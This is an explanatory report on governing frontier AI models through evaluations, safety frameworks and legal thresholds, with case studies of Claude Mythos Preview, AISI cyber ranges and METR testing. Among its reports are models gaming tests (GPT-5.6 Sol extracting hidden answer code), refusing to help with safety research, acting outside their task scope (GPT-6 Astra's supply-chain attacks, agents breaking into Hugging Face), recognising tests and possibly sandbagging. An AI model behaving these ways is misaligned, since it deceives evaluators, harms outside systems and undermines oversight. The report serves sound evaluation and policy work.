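# Governing frontier AI at the level of the model: evaluations, voluntary commitments and legal duties

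## What model-level governance is and what it assumes

Model-level governance is the set of rules and practices for artificial intelligence (AI) that apply, or differ in what they require, depending on what an individual model can do. A company practises it when it tests a new model for hacking skill before release, or promises stricter security for any model that reaches a stated level of danger. A legislature practises it when it places duties on developers of the largest models. It covers general-purpose models, which can write, program and analyse images, and especially frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws define the frontier by their own thresholds.

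Nearly all of these measures concern two decisions, how to train a model and whether to release it, and a handful of companies make both. The approach therefore works to the extent that those decisions determine what the model can later do when other people use it.

### How a frontier model comes about

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, describes development as a series of overlapping stages. Developers first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, a neural network processes this material, usually by predicting the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, whenever the prediction is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands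 of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They train it on selected examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct proof or working code. Much of a model's skill at long chains of reasoning comes from this stage, as does its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

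The public usually uses a system built around one or more models, rather than a model alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. An AI agent is a model with a scaffold that pursues a goal over many steps. Developers can deploy a model externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for their own work, and internal deployment may come well before any release. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone with the hardware can run and change a model with published weights, which is called an open-weight model.

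Developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs a tiny fraction of that, so far more people can use a frontier model, well or badly, than can make one. This gives regulators an obvious reason to focus on developers, who are few, plan their training runs long in advance, and hold the only copy of the weights until they choose to share them. After release, regulators would have to deal with millions of users.

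### Tests, promises and laws

"Model-level governance" is a recent term. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for measures based on a model's capability profile, and they describe where such measures fall short. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a frontier AI developer, and the other two work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

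The measures come in three forms. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and a pre-deployment evaluation takes place before release. Elicitation is the tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or extra computation. A test with poor elicitation underestimates the model's capabilities. Voluntary commitments are promises by developers. The most developed kind is the safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds (described levels of dangerous ability) to safeguards and release decisions. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of the model, such as refusal training, filters, access restrictions and security for the weights. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Legal duties make some of these practices mandatory for the largest models, which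 several laws identify by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation used as a proxy for capability.

Many AI policies do not depend on which model is involved. Export controls on advanced chips restrict who may buy the hardware, whatever model the buyer plans to use it for. Whistleblower protections cover employees who report a danger, however capable the company's model is.

Two papers from 2023 laid out most of this programme. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed extending model testing, which had mostly measured things like bias and truthfulness, to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do such harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would be inclined to. Its rule of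 thumb was that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it pursued goals of its own. Test results would inform decisions about whether to delay or pause training, release the model, or tighten security, and outsiders would receive reports along the way.

Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for legal regulation. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities spread fast through publication, imitation and theft. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They made no firm recommendation on which models to cover, but named a training compute threshold of 10^26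 FLOP as one simple option. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that computers perform in a training run.

The same paper listed weak points in its scheme, including its partial reliance on the assumption that highly capable models would keep requiring large resources. If millions of actors could build them, according to the paper, regulators might have to put more effort into governing use and protecting against dangerous uses.

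### Capability as a product of training

Goemans and colleagues state the central assumption a little differently, saying that what a model can do depends mainly on the compute and data used to train it. This is separate from the claim about cost. Frontier training could stay as expensive as ever while cheap additions made after training came to matter a great deal. Control over training would then remain feasible but achieve less.

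There were good empirical reasons for the assumption. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of language models and measured the loss of each, a number that expresses how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along smooth curves as the models grew, as the data grew and as compute grew. For compute C, with enough data and a model of the best size, they found

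L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and on how the text is cut into pieces. The exponent is small, so progress is expensive: ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. But the relation held over eight orders of magnitude, and details of design such as the depth or width of the network hardly mattered. Training compute is also easy to work out beforehand, at roughly six operations per parameter (that is, per weight) for each token, a token being a word or part of one. A policymaker could hardly ask for a more convenient quantity. It is a single number, known before the run starts, and it tracks performance.

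A compute threshold measures how much compute a developer uses, but the same amount can produce different results. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data, and that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, although a compute threshold would have treated the two models alike.

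Loss also doesn't directly measure what a safety regulator cares about. Average loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill jumps suddenly, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed, although other researchers attribute many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and some get worse. Its researchers trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks, and reduced the average error to about 2 percentage points, from 3.6 with the usual formula. However, their method needs the model's earlier scores and detailed loss figures, which a developer has during a training run but an authority that knows only the FLOP count does not.

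### Where else capability may sit

Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model. One source is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many attempts and choose among them. With a technique of this kind, a small open-weight model from the Qwen3 family performed as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. If that works generally, a model trained below a legal threshold can match the performance of models above it, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. The main limit, according to the same essay, is that many techniques plateau. A model of the GPT-4 generation could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. Reinforcement learning has since made models better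 at using the extra computation, so the gains available after training still depend heavily on the training itself.

The scaffold is another source. According to Goemans and colleagues, Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joins a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Big Sleep's builders also made its model, but outsiders have built comparable systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for cyber espionage.

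*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of such additions. It estimated how many times more training compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20, for fine-tuning that cost about a thousandth of the original training. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5. These are rough figures from other people's experiments on models now several generations old, and a gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gain on another. The finding on cost has aged better. The techniques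 typically cost less than 1 per cent of pre-training, so far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

Capability may also come from restricted assets that the developer and its testers do not have, such as classified data on software flaws, unpublished research on pathogens, or a government's specialised hardware. The evidence on this is thin because the holders of such assets do not publish. Goemans and colleagues mention a gain equal to a thousandfold increase in pre-training, but they take it from the 2023 survey of published techniques, so we can infer little from it about what a weapons laboratory could do. In any case, few actors hold such assets.

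The risk a model poses also depends on its user. Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that a person may supply an ability the model lacks, or hire someone who has it. A model that cannot handle laboratory equipment poses a different risk when used by a trained biologist than when used by a layperson. Users also find methods that developers missed; the standard example is the discovery that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.

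Finally, capabilities may arise from many agents acting together. Agents can divide work, share information, collude or interfere with each other, and testing one model in isolation will not show the result. Goemans and colleagues treat this largely as a future issue, along with robots and models that keep learning after release.

The paper records a serious objection to this argument, which is that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve. Its best examples of scaffolds run on models at or near the frontier, and Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. The reply is that the danger also depends on how many people can reach a given dangerous level of capability. That number grows as cheaper models improve, even if the highest level stays with the frontier developers. This seems right, and it leaves model-level governance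 with a smaller but still real role. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar position emerging in the literature on compute thresholds, which remain useful as a first screen but are not enough to support a regulatory regime alone.

### Three ways in which the approach weakens

Goemans and colleagues name three developments that would make model-level governance less effective, but concentrate on elicitation failure, in which developers find it harder to discover before release what their models can do afterwards. For example, a developer might give a model a standard set of tools and find that it cannot break into a test network, but six months later an outside team might write a scaffold that lets the same model succeed. Improvements outside the model, such as this scaffold, are only one cause of elicitation failure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from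 real use more often, which can hide an ability even from a well-equipped tester.

Mitigation failure means the developer knows about a dangerous ability but cannot contain it. For instance, a company may train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and then publish the weights, which lets a user train the refusals away on their own computer.

The remaining problem is overhang cost, the expected harm from an ability that the tests missed. It can rise even if testing gets no worse, because a missed ability can do more harm in a more capable model. Overlooked programming ability, for example, does far more damage in a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital and bank software than in one that can only repair short scripts.

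## Claude Mythos Preview: testing a model before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Only a limited group of organisations that build or maintain important software could use it, and only for cyber defence. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests and risks, the main reason for the restriction was the model's skill at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use such flaws to carry out attacks.

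A decision like this depends on a chain of reasoning, and an error at any step carries through to the end. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with the model's help. Testers can't test real harm directly, so they choose a proxy task that resembles part of the threat but hurts no one. They try to get the model's best performance on the task, record the result, and infer what the model could do outside the laboratory. The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

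### Threats and proxy tasks

Anthropic defines two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. In the second, it helps a better-resourced team with expert support to make a new weapon that could do far more damage than Covid-19. To test whether Mythos Preview could help with new weapons, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and experts judged the plans. Every plan had critical shortcomings, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the second threat model. It was less sure about known weapons, and applied its filters for that risk without waiting for a firm answer.

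The cybersecurity threat is that, if anyone could use the model, criminals could find flaws that nobody has repaired yet and break into systems faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic's proxy tasks for this threat ranged from quite artificial to entirely real. Cybench, at the artificial end, is a public set of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. In CyberGym, which is closer to real work, the model receives a general description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model.

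A third test used Firefox 147, a version of Mozilla's web browser with flaws that the company has since fixed. The model received 50 groups of crashes and had to turn one of them into a working exploit, in a simplified copy of the browser that lacked some of its normal defences. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but Anthropic found that almost every success in the 250 trials relied on the same two flaws. The testers therefore removed those two flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still did much better than the earlier models. This check was useful because a high score that depended on two lucky finds would have been weak evidence of how the model would perform on other software.

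Anthropic also had the model search software that people use every day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, reports thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. These results require little inference about whether the model could help an attacker, because it has already done part of what an attacker would want. Outsiders could not check most of the claims in April because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which will let others verify later that the company already had the details.

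Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an article on Anthropic's own research site, write that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and join these into complete attacks. This worried the testers more than the model's ability to find flaws, and they give it as a primary reason for the restricted release.

### Getting the model's best performance

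A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a dangerous-capability test only because it refuses. Anthropic therefore also ran its biological and chemical tests on a "helpful-only" version, without the training and filters that make the model harmless. It gave the model search and research tools, studied its failures, and rewrote the prompts to address them. Where it had tested several versions from different points in training, it reported the highest score. These choices all raise the result, which is appropriate for measuring how much the model could help a determined user.

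Elicitation takes time, though, and a release date limits how much testers have. The trials with human participants took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the final version had comparable abilities. External testers of the model's ability to do AI research reported that time had severely limited the number of experiments, and described their results as a lower bound. Anthropic admitted that, late in the process, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model.

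This is how the elicitation failure described in the previous section occurs in practice. Evaluators usually reply that they present their results as minimum figures and are getting better at finding the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. According to its summary of its work, raising the usual limits on computation changes a model's measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. But a minimum figure is an awkward basis for a release decision, since the developer needs to know how dangerous the model could be.

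### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks and defence. A Cybench-type puzzle tests one skill at a time, but an attacker in a company's network has to carry out many steps in the right order on many machines. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether a model can do this. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

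AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps without ever completing the attack. Performance was still improving when the models reached the token limit, so AISI expected a higher limit to produce better results.

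The range was considerably easier to attack than a well-defended network. It had no human defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and it did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. Because of these limits in the test, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

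Mythos Preview failed on a different range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding from this that power stations and factories were safe from the model. It had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test didn't properly measure what it could do with industrial equipment.

The warning proved sensible. A month later AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both versions were called Mythos Preview. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a rule that requires testing once per model can miss later improvements to it.

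### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts is a small number, and simple statistics show how small. Suppose that a model has a fixed chance p of completing a range, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for p:

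p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete The Last Ones in all ten attempts, but at 95 per cent confidence its true success rate, p, could still have been as high as about 0.26. To bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 attempts without a single success, because the number of attempts, n, must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1.

This matters because attackers can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time, a tester who runs it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing only failures and may well report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

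Small samples also make models hard to compare. The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten, which gives a 95 per cent interval for its true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The newer one succeeded in six, which gives an interval of 26 to 88 per cent. If the two had been equally good, chance would have put the newer one at least this far ahead about 18 per cent of the time. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely. Opus 4.6 scored zero out of ten but completed half of the attack's steps on average, so it was much closer to success than its score suggests.

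Even a very long series of failures would not prove that a model lacks an ability. It might also fail because it had too few tokens, poor tools or a badly written prompt, because it refused, or because the test environment was broken. More attempts only reduce the role of chance, so 299 attempts with a bad prompt would give a precise estimate of the model's success rate with that prompt, which could be well below what it can achieve with a better one.

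A success has fewer possible explanations than a failure. Mythos Preview took over the simulated network three times, so it was clearly able to do so under those conditions. A passed test is therefore stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failed one. This is inconvenient for developers, who usually hope to show that a model cannot do something when they want to release it. Passed tests still need checking, because the environment may be easier than the real world and the model may have cheated.

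### When tests become too easy

Cheating was the main difficulty when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

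The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was above 270 hours. None of these methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model that might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model for a different skill. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

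METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. An obvious criticism is that OpenAI had some control over its examiner. METR replied that, by an informal understanding, the review covered only confidential information, and that the review had changed none of METR's conclusions. But it agreed that the public should not treat the arrangement as formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

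Many tests no longer produce enough honest failures and successes to compare, which makes cheating a bigger problem. Anthropic considers Cybench too easy to be very informative about current models. AISI measures time horizons with a set of shorter cyber tasks, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what models can do, but it keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

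When tests become too easy, developers have to rely more on judgement. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. The company's capability index had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts divided the periods. Anthropic interviewed human researchers and attributed the acceleration to their discoveries. It decided that the model was below the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic said it was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model. The judgement may well be correct, but outsiders have few ways to check it.

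The other response is to build harder tests. AISI spent five months on a new range called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every run they completed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve attempts. By the same reasoning as above, twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent.

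The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 299 attempts calculated earlier would cost around $50,000. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but finding enough suitable tasks would remain difficult.

AISI listed many reservations. Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. It was also smaller and tidier than most company networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that many real networks may be less secure than this one. Even so, a test that AISI had expected to last into 2027 separated the models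 only briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successors always did, so the range is now of little use for measuring how much better the next model is.

Some tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, uses a set of 226 challenges in four levels of difficulty, which can measure improvements that a single range cannot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any at the hardest level.

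### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

The tests described so far mostly measure ability. The alignment evaluations described in the previous section instead test how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with the research.

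In September 2026 AISI published a behaviour test of GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, the model completed an attack outside the permitted scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

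OpenAI, by contrast, reported in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company. Both findings may be accurate. OpenAI used tasks from its normal work, while AISI drew on information from earlier incidents, and a model can behave better on average but worse in one kind of situation. That situation may matter more to a regulator, because a rare failure in a capable system can do a lot of damage.

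Both organisations acknowledge that the model may have known it was being tested, and AISI named this as the main limitation of its results. The problem affects ability tests, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. But it is more serious for behaviour tests, because they are meant to show how the model will act when it isn't being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only for its duration.

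Concealing a test from a model is difficult. AISI reported in April 2026 that it had placed an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform and taken precautions to conceal where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

Evaluators have some ways to address this. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited chain of thought, the text the model writes while working on a problem. METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR also warned that if a future model misbehaves much less, it may have either improved or learned to avoid detection. METR believes no ordinary test before release can determine which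 has happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The meaning of a result also depends on whether the safeguards are on. AISI normally asks developers to switch off their cyber filters because, it says, it wants to measure what a model can do under the conditions of a capable human attacker. Such a test shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, and what would happen if they failed or if someone stole the model's weights, but not what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI made this point in its defence after the Zero Energy results. In remarks reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections.

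This is a fair reply, but it depends on how well the protections work, which has to be tested with the safeguards on. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI evaluated GPT-5.5's safeguards separately from its ability. A reader who sees only one of the two results can easily overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### The decision to restrict Mythos Preview

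The system card states that Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to hold the model back. The company decided to do so on its own judgement, after it had begun using an early version internally on 24 February. Before that internal use, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its systems, the first time it had arranged such a review.

Project Glasswing, the restricted release, began with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, so that defenders could search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable tool. It monitored use for abuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders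 testing a system often have to do what attackers do. It therefore relied mainly on its choice of users to prevent misuse, where a public release would rely on filters.

Critics doubted that the model justified this treatment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. AISI's tests partly support the comparison. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. But the public used GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so its uneventful launch is little evidence that releasing such a model without them would be safe. AISI's results also independently confirm that Mythos Preview was a real advance in April.

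Others objected to the power the arrangement gave Anthropic. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that a private company now had the means to attack much of the world's software, and that thieves had a stronger reason to steal the model. Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but it kept control of access in the meantime. The independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

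Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announces access for about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries. By then, checking and repairing the flaws was the slowest part of the work. Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, so even if it restricted its own model, it could not control how long defenders would have before someone else released a similar one.

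On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single restricted group with three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work. All three include Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block cyber requests.

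## Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks: promises tied to capability thresholds

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview even though its own safety framework did not require it to. A safety framework is supposed to set out what a company will do with a dangerous model before it has one, so that it does not have to decide in the week of a launch.

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment. The "if" is a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a science graduate build a biological weapon, and a test of whether a model has reached it. The "then" is a set of safeguards the company must have in place. If it cannot provide them, it must hold back the release or stop training. In its explanation of the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) writes that it chose this form because many of the risks did not yet exist when it wrote the first in September 2023.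 Language models were then essentially chat interfaces, and nobody could write detailed safety rules for their successors.

Such a commitment can fail in several ways, and Anthropic has had trouble with all of them. The threshold may be too vague to apply, the test may be inconclusive, the safeguards may be unachievable, or the company may rewrite the promise.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

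Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for each of the two threat models from the previous section, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. CB-1 concerns models that help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

Testing whether a model has reached CB-1 has proved difficult. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can know a lot of biology and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. A large trial with real laboratory work, which Anthropic supported, was also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Because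 of this kind of uncertainty, Anthropic activated the safeguards for the models concerned as a precaution in May 2025.

These safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, ways of getting round the safeguards, and protects the model's weights against theft. It promises to keep protections at least this strong for any model at CB-1, whatever its competitors do. The if-then commitment has worked more or less as intended here, although it was never firmly established that the capability threshold had been reached.

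A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote in the policy gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top universities. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compared each model with the one before, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model appearing to cross the threshold.

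For CB-2, Anthropic promises much less than it believes is necessary. It would extend protections of at least the ASL-3 standard to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. It recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal its weights, but says it cannot commit to following its recommendations unilaterally.

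Anthropic also revised the threshold's definition in May 2026, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely. The nearest equivalent in the 2025 policy covered models that could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by accelerating existing processes. A model might do that without being able to replace a leading specialist, and so cross the old threshold but not the new one. The new definition describes a clearer danger but appears harder to meet.

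### High and Critical in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows the same pattern in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes its general rules. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes. OpenAI must then have appropriate security during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

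Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it can remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The Critical threshold includes the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

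The two levels differ mainly in where the harm could start. With a High model, the main concern is what customers might do, and OpenAI can protect the public by limiting the release. A Critical model could do serious damage from inside the company, because an employee might misuse it, a spy might steal it, or the model might attack an outside system during a test. An attack of this last kind had already happened by the time OpenAI first used the Critical designation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

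OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model. According to Axios, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began to offer selected organisations a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, with wider access to follow.

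OpenAI's framework allows the company to classify a model as Critical and start selling it in the same week, because the designation requires adequate safeguards but does not prohibit release. OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The commitment therefore depends mostly on how OpenAI interprets the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and an outsider cannot easily tell when the company has failed to meet that standard.

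### How other developers' policies compare

METR examined twelve companies' policies and found that nine used capability thresholds. All twelve companies promised safeguards for released models, and eleven promised to protect model weights. Nine policies had conditions for halting a release, and only eight had conditions for halting development, which is probably the most expensive promise a developer can make.

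Most of the companies describe their thresholds in words, as Anthropic does, but xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but models quickly outgrow their tests, as the previous section showed, and a score on an outdated test is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A verbal description stays useful for longer, but someone has to judge whether the model fits it, and so far that has usually been the developer.

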